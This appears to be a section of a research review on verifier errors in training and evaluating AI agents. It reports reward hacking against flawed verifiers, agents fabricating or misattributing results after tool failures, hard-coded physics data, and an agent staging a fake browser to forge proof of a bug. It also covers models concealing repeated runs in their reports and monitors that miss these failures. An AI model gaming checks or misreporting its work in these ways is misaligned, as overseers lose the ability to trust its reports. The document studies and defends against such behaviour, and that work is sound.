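When a problem's stored answer is wrong, correct attempts always fail and some wrong ones pass, so the model learns the mistake. This is worst when the model already tends to make that mistake. Zhu and Kang took their wrong answers from the same model they trained, and its attempts earned about two and a half times as much reward on average when graded against those answers as against correct ones. If the tests only miss a bug, correct attempts pass too, so training never favours wrong attempts as a group over correct ones, though it may fail to discourage them. When no attempt can pass, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem.

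This also explains why the MBPP model lost 30 points with 50% random noise, far more than Zhu and Kang's model lost with half its answers wrong. Random reversal at that rate makes J zero on every problem, whereas a half-wrong answer key still leaves half the problems with a reliable check. The models and tasks were different, so the sizes of the losses aren't directly comparable. The corrected algorithm probably failed because it relied on an average error rate, which was accurate neither for the problems with correct answers in the key nor for those with wrong ones.

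### Training on leaky and repaired tests

Tests that miss bugs are the most common persistent error in coding tasks. Rajan found many in an audit of software benchmarks and called for an experiment training models on weak and repaired tests under equal conditions. Zhang (2026) ran such an experiment on MBPP in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* and preregistered the main analysis before collecting the data.

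Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP problems for 400 steps, basing the reward on either MBPP's original tests, about three per problem, or about 105 automatically generated tests per problem that replaced them. Zhang did five runs with each set of tests and kept everything else the same, then used extra generated tests to score all the models on 292 new problems.

Before training, Zhang also had the model write 16 solutions to each problem. About 15% of the solutions that passed the original tests failed the generated ones, so the original tests accepted some incorrect solutions.

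The leak did little measurable harm. Models trained with the generated tests finished 0.20 points ahead on the new problems. Zhang had decided in advance to accept a gap reliably below 1.5 points, and the upper bound on the gap was 0.75. The 1.5-point margin is generous, however, because training raised scores by only 1.6 to 2.9 points. The leak could still have removed about a third of that improvement.

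In the other preregistered results, the solutions written before training predicted well which problems would produce false rewards. On problems where those solutions had exposed a leak, 45.9% of rewarded attempts failed the generated tests, compared with 2.1% on the remaining problems. Two other small models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, showed the same pattern. A model learning to exploit the gaps should have collected a growing share of false rewards, but Zhang found no such growth, even in new 800-step training runs with those two models. The evidence against growth is fairly strong for the DeepSeek model, but the test could easily have missed a modest rise for the Llama model.

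Zhang labels several further findings exploratory because they come from analyses made after seeing the data. A review of all 2,821 rewarded attempts that failed the generated tests found real bugs in about 48% of them, with a margin of roughly 36% to 61%. The others failed for reasons such as faulty generated tests, invalid test inputs and time limits. The first estimate was 69%, but it fell as the review found more of these other failures. So even a suite of a hundred tests is a poor guide to how much wrong code a smaller suite lets through.

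The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. Training therefore seems to have rewarded existing errors rather than taught the models to look for gaps in the tests. The rewards also overstated progress, since they were 8.4 points higher with the original tests, with no matching gain on new problems. Zhang estimates that repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the false rewards.

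An exploratory comparison found no consistent effect on new problems whose original tests were leaky. After training with the original tests, the Qwen model did 1.6 points worse on these problems and the DeepSeek model did 1.4 points better. All the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and solved short problems, so the results don't show what a stronger model would do with the same tests over a longer run.

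### When the model learns to pass the check

The theory of random noise assumes that the verifier's error rates stay the same while the model changes. But models sometimes learn to pass the check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking, and the error rates then change. Gupta and Joshi report reward hacking with LLM judges, other learned verifiers, and programs that check only part of the task. In one set of ten training runs with an LLM judge, five collapsed.

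The FPR is an average over the wrong attempts the model currently makes. Suppose 5% of them share a flaw that the verifier always misses, and it catches all the others. The FPR is then 0.05. With a TPR of 0.9, J is 0.85, and the theory predicts steady progress. But the flawed attempts always pass, while correct ones pass 90% of the time, so training reinforces a flawed attempt more, on average, than a correct one. If flawed attempts replace the other wrong ones during training, the FPR approaches 1 and J approaches −0.1, so the verifier passes wrong attempts more often than correct ones.

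How far this goes depends on how often the model already produces such attempts and on whether they conflict with solving the task. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this by adding errors to a perfect verifier for arithmetic problems. One version also accepted answers that were close to the right one. Within about 50 steps, nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass, so the rewards no longer separated right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy levelled off below the level reached with a perfect verifier.

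Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range by allowing near misses on only one side of the right answer. This verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but training with it went worse. With another added error, accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a perfect verifier. When errors follow a pattern, an error rate measured before training, or a J calculated from it, therefore predicts the outcome poorly.

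Consistent false negatives were less dangerous, because a model can learn to avoid them and still do the task. One verifier rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct work. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and improved after some delay.

A rising reward does not show whether reward hacking is occurring, because the reward can rise while correctness falls. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of attempts and 10% of those are wrong, so 54% of all attempts are accepted and correct. Later it accepts 80%, but 40% of those are wrong, so the share that is accepted and correct falls to 48%. The reward has risen by 20 percentage points while correctness has fallen by 6. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the general condition for this: the correctness lost to a higher error rate among accepted attempts must exceed the correctness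 gained from accepting more attempts. The problem can also compound, because accepted errors have more influence on the next update as they become more common.

Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone cannot reveal whether a verifier is accepting wrong attempts. They compare two tasks with the same prompts and the same verifier. Every accepted attempt is correct in the first task, but some are wrong in the second. Training never uses the true labels, so both tasks produce the same attempts, rewards and parameter changes, and no monitor that relies only on that record can distinguish them. A reviewer who understands the task can, but only by using knowledge from outside the record. The proof assumes a verifier that never rejects correct attempts, though false negatives would hardly make the record more informative about accepted errors.

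Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted attempts and using the resulting labels to correct each update. In their experiment with a language model, this reversed a decline in correctness. Egashira and colleagues switched to the perfect verifier at regular intervals. Using it for one step in ten was enough to rescue runs that had levelled off, but preventing a collapse required using it for every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the behaviour that the faulty verifier rewarded and combined it with correct reasoning.

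Synthetic data can also transfer reward hacking from one model to another. One experiment that Gupta and Joshi review fine-tuned six models on another model's attempts, only 1.2% of which involved reward hacking. During later reinforcement learning, two of the six began reward hacking within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Filtering the fine-tuning data by true correctness, instead of by the flawed verifier's results, removed the inherited behaviour.

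## Why do agents report results they never obtained, and which checks catch it?

An agent that can't get the data it needs can say so, or it can give an answer anyway. The unfounded answer often looks better because it has the right format and finishes the task, so a pipeline that checks only for a complete answer will save that trajectory as a success. Fabrication means stating a result that the agent never obtained. Misattribution means reporting a real number for the wrong experiment, metric or run. Researchers define these terms differently, so the rates they report are not directly comparable.

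### Incomplete data

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) introduces RetryRealistic, an environment for testing what agents do when a tool fails. The agents work with real files, small databases, a local web server and a command line. When an agent makes a particular call, the environment produces one of nine faults, such as a locked database, a file the agent isn't allowed to read, or a result with some rows missing. Each of the 30 tasks has a known answer and a way around the fault. Four agents made 2,100 attempts with a fault, and Claude Opus 5.5 compared every final answer with the truth. A run counts as an honest failure if the agent said the data were unavailable or gave no result.

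| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Stated results that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 8% |

The last column shows fabricated runs as a share of all runs that stated a result. This share matters most to someone who sees only the answers.

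Kaynar and colleagues count any wrong or unsupported value as fabrication, a much broader category than made-up values. In one task, the revenue in a table adds up to $48,750. A truncated read returned half of the rows, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total for the whole table. It had added correctly, but it had never obtained the full total. A plain arithmetic mistake would also count as fabrication.

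Fabrication rates varied widely by fault, from 38.3% of runs with partial data to 15.3% with a permission denial and 6.1% with a locked database. The figure for partial data is probably too low, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired. After a permission denial, agents usually admitted failure. But they found the right answer in only 6.6% of those runs, so when they did state a result, it was wrong about 70% of the time, compared with 49% for partial data.

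Kaynar and colleagues attribute the high rate for partial data to what they call silent ingestion. The agent accepts the faulty data as valid and builds its answer on them, so it never considers whether to admit a failure. This can happen with half a table, which looks like a complete one, but not with a permission error. Where the fault returned incomplete or garbled data, the agent repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. Repeating the call would have helped little because this environment returns the same faulty result again. The agent has to notice the gap in some other way, such as by querying the database for the table's row count.

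To test this explanation, the researchers kept the tasks, the tools and the moment of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after partial data, 19.8% after a valid but empty result, and 16.0% after a message that the data were unavailable. So much of the fabrication depends on what the tool returns, though even an accurate error message doesn't prevent it altogether.

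Written reasoning gives the agent a chance to notice that something is missing. When the agents had to act without it, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of all runs, while the share of correct answers stayed the same. Adding an instruction never to fabricate a value lowered the rate to 13.7%. But it didn't lower the rate on partial data (38% before and 40% after), because an agent that hasn't noticed the gap doesn't know the instruction applies.

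### Failures that the tool does not report

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, separated failures that a tool reports from failures it doesn't. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for exact values from fictional company systems, such as an account balance, and forced it to call a tool that never returned anything usable. They counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value the data couldn't support, or if it declined for a false reason, such as a nonexistent policy.

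Across 688 questions, 14.1% of the responses were dishonest, but none were dishonest when the tool returned an error status. The rate was 45.3% when the tool reported success but replaced the value with a "redacted" placeholder, and 23.3% when it replaced the value with corrupted text instead. These rates include answers that repeat the placeholder or corrupted text as if it were the balance. A customer would notice such an answer at once, so the rates are a weaker measure of how often the model made up a believable number.

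Truncated responses led to dishonesty 3.5% of the time, compared with 38.3% for partial data in RetryRealistic. Sethi and colleagues cut the truncated responses off before the requested value, so it was obviously missing, whereas a sum over half a table looks complete.

When the model was instructed to write a line before answering that stated whether the retrieval was OK or FAILED, the share of dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. When it was told to verify the data but given no set way to report failure, the share was 4.5% to 6.5%. The prompts of nine widely used agent frameworks contain no instruction for handling a failed retrieval.

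The status line is also simple for a pipeline to check. More than 99% of the responses marked FAILED were honest, while nearly half of the responses without the line were fabrications. But every tool response in the experiment was unusable, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore can't show how often the instruction makes a model reject good data.

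It would be safer to turn silent failures into reported ones before the model sees them. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026), an article on making Earth-science data usable for agents, proposes that archives send a manifest with each delivery, stating what the agent requested, what it received and what the archive left out. With such a manifest, a few lines of ordinary code would have caught the half-empty revenue table.

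### A monitor for final answers

Kaynar and colleagues also built a monitor that watches the agent from outside. Once an error has appeared in a run, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the four agents, reviews each further step and can send the agent advice, up to five times. When the agent submits an answer, the monitor applies four stages, of which only the last uses a language model:

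1. Grounding extracts the main values from the answer and rejects it if none of them appears in any tool output.
2. Surfacing deals with answers that contain no value a program can check. It asks the agent to restate its result and then checks that.
3. Recomputation works out sums, averages and counts again from the rows the agent retrieved, and rejects an answer that differs. It runs before grounding can reject anything, because a correct total may not appear in any tool output.
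4. The drift check asks whether the answer addresses the question that the task posed.

After a rejection, the agent can revise its answer and submit it once more, so a mistaken rejection needn't cost a correct answer.

With the monitor, correct recovery rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Among the runs that stated a result, the share that gave a wrong one fell from 28% to 16%. Some of the improvement may come from the stronger model's advice during the run rather than from the checks at the end. Claude Haiku fabricated 6.9 percentage points less often with the monitor, but it was also correct 5.7 points less often.

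An early version of the monitor asked a language model whether the final answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones. The model had no independent way to find the right answer, so it had to judge by plausibility. A correct answer that the agent reached indirectly after an error can look as doubtful as an invented one. Without a monitor, correct answers were also 2.6 times as common as fabricated ones, so even a veto that is clearly better than chance will reject many correct answers.

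The code stages do little about silent ingestion. If the agent totals the half-table and reports $32,000, recomputing the total from the same rows gives the same figure. On partial data, the monitor without its drift check left fabrication at 40.7%, no better than with no monitor, and the full version reduced it only to 32.1%. In 224 of those 324 runs the monitor never acted, because there was no error to trigger it.

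Grounding also rejects an answer only if none of the main values appears in a tool output, so an answer with one real number and several invented ones can pass. Recomputation sometimes rejected correct answers because it identified the wrong calculation for the task, for example when the task asked for a converted total.

### Answers written before the tool has run

Some agents report tool results without having run a tool, and the design of the harness can be largely responsible. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 models on simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tasks. The harness was designed to run each action the model wrote as text and return the result, until the model wrote a final answer. But nothing made the model stop after writing an action, and the harness gave priority to any final answer it found. A model could write a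 request for the weather in Mumbai and go straight on to an answer that included a temperature, and the harness would end the run without executing the request.

The proprietary models made no tool call in 469 runs of one experiment. In 462 of these, the model wrote an action and a final answer in a single response. Depending on the model, 0% to 42.5% of runs contained a result with no tool output to support it. These percentages are lower bounds because Gurram's detection rule misses about a third of the runs that an LLM judge flags.

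A harness can prevent most of this by cutting off the model's output after an action, or by rejecting a final answer that follows an action it hasn't run. Native function calling, in which the model's interface keeps tool calls separate from ordinary text, should also help. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of its runs in this harness and in 93.5% with native function calling. A pipeline that filters trajectories can easily check for this by counting the calls that the log shows the harness executed.

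Checks that examine only the answer are bad at catching results the agent never obtained. One common shortcut, which looks for words from a reference text in the answer, passed 63.4% of 306 Gemini 2.0 Flash runs. Gurram's validator replays the simulated tools and compares the calls, their arguments, the resulting records and the values in the answer with the expected ones. By this test, only 5.6% of the runs were correct, and in 94% the model had executed no tool. Rejection sampling based on the word comparison would have kept about 194 runs, of which at most 17 were correct.

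Gurram also tried a lightweight runtime monitor that withheld an answer after repeated tool errors, or if the answer contained a number found in no tool output. On 186 tasks where the monitor withheld GPT-4o-mini's answer, the same model running without it had been wrong 100 times. Withholding as many answers at random would have caught about 130 wrong ones. The number check resembles the grounding stage in RetryRealistic, but it treated list numbering and parts of dates as claims, which shows that such a check depends heavily on picking out the right values.

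An agent can also report a number that a tool did return but that doesn't answer the request. In another experiment, the harness changed one argument in the agent's first call, for example from London to Manchester. When the altered call ran without an error, the share of wrong final answers rose from 26% to 71%, and agents rarely repeated the call with the correct argument. A grounding check would accept Manchester's temperature because it appears in the tool output. To catch this error, a program has to compare the arguments of the executed call with the request.

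### Invented data files

Research agents have many more opportunities to misreport, because they may run experiments for hours and then write a paper about them. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding from MLR-Bench, a test of open-ended machine-learning research, that roughly 80% of its coding-agent tasks had fabricated or invalid results. That figure includes both made-up numbers and numbers from experiments that were faulty in other ways.

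*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can reproduce the numerical results of 30 published physics papers from the text alone. In several tasks, the agent wrote a plausible simulation that crashed, failed to converge or ran too slowly. Instead of looking for the cause, it invented values for the required data tables, using a simplified formula, a fitted curve or constants typed into the code.

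One of the tasks required a method that simulates many interacting quantum particles by sweeping back and forth along a chain of them. The agent's program had all the expected parts, but the sweeping stage only repeated the warm-up. The scripts for the figures bypassed the simulation and plotted exponential curves with decay constants that the agent had typed in. Some of the values were wrong by orders of magnitude, but the files would have passed any check that tested only their format.

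The instructions prohibited hard-coded results. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents drift away from such instructions over a long run, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. PRBench shows how this kind of fabrication happens but doesn't report how often.

Physicists had already reproduced every paper and supplied the correct numbers, so the invented data could be recognised. A pipeline that generates new research tasks has no correct numbers to compare against. Rerunning the agent's code doesn't reveal invented data either, because a script that plots a made-up curve will plot the same curve again, so somebody or something has to read the code.

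Kuznetsov and colleagues automate part of this. During development, they saw agents respond to a failed download by filling the missing variables from a random-number generator. Their system now stops the run when this happens, and they recommend a program that scans the agent's code before execution and rejects hard-coded result arrays. In an experiment they describe, a language model detected planted flaws in agents' research with 55% accuracy from the paper alone, and with 82% accuracy when it also had the code and execution logs. A pipeline that saves only the finished paper therefore discards much of the evidence a verifier needs.

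### Papers that do not match the work

Newer agents seem to invent data outright much less often than they misreport in other ways. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee and colleagues collected 15 unpublished research directions, nearly all from scientists with ties to US national laboratories. Nine agents each wrote a paper on every direction, and GPT-6-Astra then inspected the papers, code and logs. Of the 135 submissions, 114 failed its integrity check. In 90 submissions the paper and the code disagreed, in 85 the reported numbers didn't match the records, and in 68 the paper reported work that the agent had not done. Only two presented hard-coded results as computed ones.

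A paper fails if it misses any one of about 18 criteria, so an agent that met each criterion 95% of the time would still fail on about 60% of its papers. This strictness doesn't explain all the failures, because six of the nine agents would still not have passed a single paper if the threshold were 90% of the criteria. GPT-6-Astra did best, passing on 11 of its 15 papers, but it was also the judge.

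*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the judge matters by having Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. It passed 12 of them, while the original judge had passed 6. Both judges found the fewest faults in the papers by OpenAI's agents. The ranking of the developers may therefore be fairly solid, but a figure such as 114 out of 135 depends on the judge.

The agents checked their own work, but often badly. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four types of model at two sizes, but its launch script included them at only one size. It then built a completion checker from the list in that script, and the checker reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete when four planned runs had never started. The check contained the same mistake as the work, as with generated tasks where one model writes both the solution and the test. A check built from the original plan could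 have revealed the missing runs. Lee and colleagues read 64 trajectories by hand and found overly lenient self-checks in 58.

### Real numbers from the wrong source

When a judge finds that a paper contradicts its records, a developer still doesn't know whether the agent invented the number or copied the wrong one. To find out, Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Forty-five were settings or extraction errors rather than results. The agent's files supported 158 of the other 211 but not the remaining 53.

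Only 6 of the 53 unsupported numbers had no source in the files. The other 47 were in the files but measured something other than what the papers claimed. One paper reported a standard deviation as an average error, and another reported the baseline's score as the new method's. A third reported that a quantum circuit grew by a factor of 1.57, when the only 1.57 in the files was the duration of a step in seconds. After correcting for how they chose the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of the unsupported numbers are misattributed in this way.

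That share may be too high, because the files contain so many numbers that almost any value appears somewhere in them. When the researchers shifted reported values slightly to make them certainly wrong, 88% still matched an entry. A number the agent made up would usually match an entry by chance too, and the annotators would label it as taken from the wrong source, as may have happened with the 1.57.

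The estimate also leaves out whole numbers, which the researchers did not extract. It therefore doesn't cover a paper that claims ten repetitions when the agent ran nine, or 400 rounds of training when the logs show 320. The original judge often found such claims of work that never took place.

Even if the true share is lower, searching the files for a reported value is not enough to verify it. A program that did only this accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample, because it could not check whether a number belonged to the experiment the paper describes.

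### Tracing a number to its source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a checker that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the same number in the files. For a number in running text, these are the words within about 160 characters. For a number in a table, they are the row label, the column heading and the caption. In the result files, they are the names of the fields or columns that lead to the value, and the file's own name. The program finds every entry that rounds to the reported value, leaves out large dumps of raw data, and gives each remaining entry a score:

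score = shared words / √(words in either × words around the claim)

Suppose the text around the claim has six meaningful words and the entry's labels have four, with three in common. That makes seven different words, so the score is 3/√(7 × 6) = 0.46, which is above the checker's minimum of 0.12.

The checker also requires the reported value to score higher than ten decoys. If the reported value is 0.8749, the checker repeats the search for nearby values such as 0.8747 and 0.8751, with the same surrounding words. If a decoy scores as well as the reported value, the match could easily be a coincidence, so the checker doesn't certify the number.

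One paper reported a half-chain entropy of 0.8749 bits, and a result file contained 0.87487 under the name "half_chain_entropy_bits". That entry scored 0.38 and no decoy matched it, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. The value occurred 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify the number. The annotators agreed with the checker in both cases.

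The checker certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and 78 of those (92%) were traceable to the right source. But in papers the researchers had set aside for the final test, it certified only about 23% of the numbers, and 19 of the 31 it left uncertified in the labelled sample were traceable. A filter that kept only papers with every number certified would discard nearly all the honest ones. An uncertified number is therefore a reason to look further, but it does not establish misconduct.

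Claude Opus 5.5, a language model given the same evidence as the annotators, erred in the opposite direction from the program. It recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. Of 129 numbers not used for tuning, the program and the model both accepted 52, and 51 of these were right. The two therefore work well together, with the program certifying the numbers it can and the model sorting the rest for people to check.

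The decoys did not improve precision on the labelled numbers, because most of the errors there were real values in the wrong place, which the word comparison already catches. But they do protect against invented values. The checker certified 18.9% of values constructed to be wrong when it had no decoys, and 1.3% when it had them.

Differences between agents are harder to interpret. The checker certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6-Astra's papers but only 14% in Claude Opus 5.5's, which the original judge had rated highly. Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap to how traceable the numbers are, because the checker seemed to find the same share of traceable numbers for different agents in their labelled sample. But that share averages only about a third, and to certify 76% of GPT-6-Astra's numbers, the checker must have found far more than a third of its traceable ones. Part of the gap probably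 reflects how clearly each agent labels its files.

The checker also doesn't verify that the data in the files is real. If an agent writes made-up data into a table with sensible column names, as in PRBench, the numbers in its paper will match the table and pass the check. A pipeline also needs a check on how the files were produced, such as a scan of the code for hard-coded results.

Misattribution is easier to prevent than to detect. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents insert values into the paper directly from the result files instead of retyping them. They expect this to remove most of the errors they saw. Direct insertion would also record which field each number came from, though an agent can still choose the wrong field.

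### What fabricated trajectories might teach a student

None of these studies trained a model on fabricated trajectories and measured whether it then fabricated more. It is reasonable to infer from how SFT works that such training would increase fabrication, and the experiment that Gupta and Joshi reviewed showed that reward hacking can pass from one model to another through fine-tuning data. But cheating a verifier and misreporting a result are different behaviours, and one may transfer more easily than the other.

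The effect probably also depends on the kind of fabrication. If a trajectory contains a temperature that no tool returned, the student learns to write numbers that have no basis in its context. In the truncated revenue table, the wrong total is the correct sum of the rows the student can see. Imitating that run teaches the student to add up a table, which is correct when the table is complete. Deleting such runs may therefore help less than adding runs in which the agent notices that rows are missing.

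Ordinary filters keep few examples of honest failure. A filter that keeps only correct answers discards honest failures along with fabrications, and honest failures made up 37.1% of the runs in RetryRealistic. The student's training data then contain no examples of an agent reporting that the data were unavailable. In reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, an honest failure and a wrong guess both earn 0. If guesses are right 2% of the time, guessing earns 0.02 on average, so training favours guessing over reporting the failure.

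Sethi and colleagues suggest using their status line as a training target, which would at least give the model a correct way to report a failure. A developer could also adopt the three grades from RetryRealistic and reward an honest report of failure more than a fabrication but less than a correct answer. The agent might then learn to give up on tasks it could have finished. If the pipeline injects the faults itself, the developer knows which data the agent could still have reached, and can limit this problem by withholding the reward for reporting failure when there was a way around the fault.

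## How does human review after the fact differ, and how can the two be combined?

Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program traces the numbers in a paper to an agent's files. It certified fewer than half of the numbers and left the rest for people to check. Human reviewers can notice faults that nobody thought to write a check for, but they are slow and expensive, and they start only after the agent has finished.

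| | Automated check during generation | Human review of finished work |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | During a run or between attempts | After the batch exists |
| Coverage | Every attempt | Usually a sample |
| Main cost | Computing time | Hours of expert work |
| What the reviewer sees | Whatever the harness supplies, often including logs and records | Often only the finished patch or paper |
| Independence from the generator | Low when one model writes both the work and the check | High, although polished work can mislead people too |
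| Errors it finds best | Breaches of a condition that somebody wrote down | Work that meets every written condition but misses the point |

The engineers who repaired SWE-Bench Pro spent 404 hours on its 731 tasks, or about 33 minutes per task. At that pace, one person working full time would need about eight years to read the 27,164 trajectories that the SKT pipeline collected.

### What a late verdict can still change

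When the agent that repairs the date function fails a test, it edits the function again. The finished trajectory then contains a correct patch and an example of an agent recovering from a failed test, neither of which would exist without the test. In reinforcement learning, the test result also changes the model that makes the next attempts.

A reviewer who reads finished work can only accept it, repair it or discard it. If the model never solved a hard problem, the reviewer won't find a correct solution among its attempts.

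Repairing the work can take more effort than redoing it. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a researcher at the group, which studies progress in AI, had Claude Opus 4.5 write an article about a survey of AI forecasts. The first draft had no graphs and left out some of the survey's questions. The researcher gave two rounds of feedback, around forty comments in all. The revisions fixed some faults and introduced others, and in the end the researcher preferred to rewrite the article from scratch.

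Correcting an agent's output by hand can also make it worse as training data. If a reviewer corrects the last line of a patch, the agent's earlier steps no longer lead to it, and a student model is trained on that mismatch. Correcting the task or the test and running the agent again avoids this.

A reviewer's finding can improve more of the data when a developer turns it into an automated check. Suppose a reviewer notices that a patch treats 2100 as a leap year, which the tests missed. Discarding that patch removes one bad example, but the developer can also add a test for 28 February 2100, run it on every saved patch, and remove all those with the same bug, including those nobody read. If the pipeline also kept its rejected attempts, correcting a faulty test and rerunning it can recover good patches that it wrongly rejected.

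In *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, Luu reports that a workflow with heavy testing and no code review produced much better software than any review-based workflow Luu had seen. This is one engineer's experience, not a measurement, but it fits the difference in coverage. A new test runs on every attempt, while a reviewer covers about two attempts an hour.

A check that influences the work has a drawback, which is that an agent can adapt to it. Luu once asked a coding agent which change to a program had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, the agent named a plausible change and said that a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for video proof, and the agent supplied a video of the feature working before the change and failing after it. When Luu tried both versions by hand, the bug did not appear as it had in the video, because the agent had built an artificial browser environment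 to stage the failure. Asking for stronger evidence had led the agent to produce a more convincing fake. Luu's manual check exposed it because the agent had no part in that check.

An agent cannot adapt to a reviewer's verdicts if it never sees them. This protection weakens if developers repeatedly adjust the pipeline to the same reviewers' verdicts, because the model then learns what those reviewers tend to approve.

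### What people find in work that passes its tests

In software, the gap between passing tests and satisfying a human reviewer can be large. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers decide which proposed changes enter a project's code. The four reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 tasks, and 265 of these patches had passed the benchmark's tests. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch.

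Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with their own past decisions, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had adopted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model whose patches they accept 34% of the time scores 50%.

Even with this correction, maintainers would have merged only about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests, compared with 35 points lower without the correction.

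Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the reported problem, and some broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Whether those count as false positives depends on what the developer wants. A user who needs a working program may not care about style, but a student model trained on such patches learns to write the same way.

METR did not let the agents revise their patches after feedback, as human contributors usually can. OpenAI notes that the tasks in such benchmarks come from long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so a single attempt is a hard test for anyone. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old, and current models may do better. (METR had earlier reviewed 18 tasks with its own staff, but those involved changes of more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 here, so the two results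 aren't directly comparable.)

Many other kinds of work have no test suite. Epoch AI argues that benchmarks need automatic grading, which limits them to clean tasks with a definite end. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) instead tested models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards for employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

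One of the faults they found would be very hard for a program to detect. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The 22% figure was real and came from the right experiment, so a program that traces numbers to their source could well have certified it. Only someone who asked why the runs had failed would have seen that the conclusion was wrong.

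Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of many benchmarks. A top benchmark score therefore did not guarantee acceptable work, though the tasks and standards came from one organisation.

### What reviewers miss

A reviewer who reads only the finished product depends on the agent's account of how it was made. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, built a system that starts from a published paper and its code, tries to improve the method, and writes a new paper. An automated reviewer gave its papers a score of 5.75, compared with 2.75 to 3.30 for three earlier systems. But the system invented results when asked for new experiments, and reviewers could not detect this from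 the paper.

To guard against invented experimental results, the system lets the coding agent write programs but not run them, and the harness executes each one. This ensures that the experiments take place, but it doesn't stop a model from later describing others that never took place.

Real results can also mislead if a reader doesn't know how many attempts came before them. Jr. AI Scientist tries up to 50 changes to a method and stops when one scores higher than the original. If the changes have no effect and each has an even chance of scoring higher or lower, at least one of the first five will score higher 97% of the time. To judge the result, a reviewer needs to know how many changes the system tried, or see the successful one tested again on fresh data.

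The full record of an agent's work can reveal what its final report omits or plays down. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that neither model had seen, and gave each 3,000 hours of GPU time. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation gave them a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats in its transcript as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final report. Sol left its repeats out of its report.

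After the researchers excluded the improvements that came from these repeats, Fable 5's technique brought no gain. Sol's brought 35% of the published technique's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after a correction for how much it slowed down training. The two reports had made the methods sound useful and new. Owen and Bye conclude that people would have to check all of such an agent's research, which removes much of the benefit of using it.

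Outside reviewers rarely have a record this complete. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 24 systems that carry out research, most of them based on language models. Code was available for 83% of the systems, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces that a reviewer needs to reproduce a run. The same percentage had a stated method for checking that their ideas were new. The sample is small. The survey's coders agreed less often about novelty checks than about released files, so the figure for seeds and traces is more reliable.

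*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) compares an automated reviewer of papers with a review that also covers the files behind them. The wider review found three kinds of failure, and the paper concludes that the automated reviewer can't be trusted on its own.

Reviewers also miss faults in material they check. Engineers screened 1,699 problems for SWE-bench Verified and OpenAI kept 500, but its later audit found serious faults in about 82 of the 500. The auditors used automated results to choose which problems to read, checking only those that a strong model had repeatedly failed.

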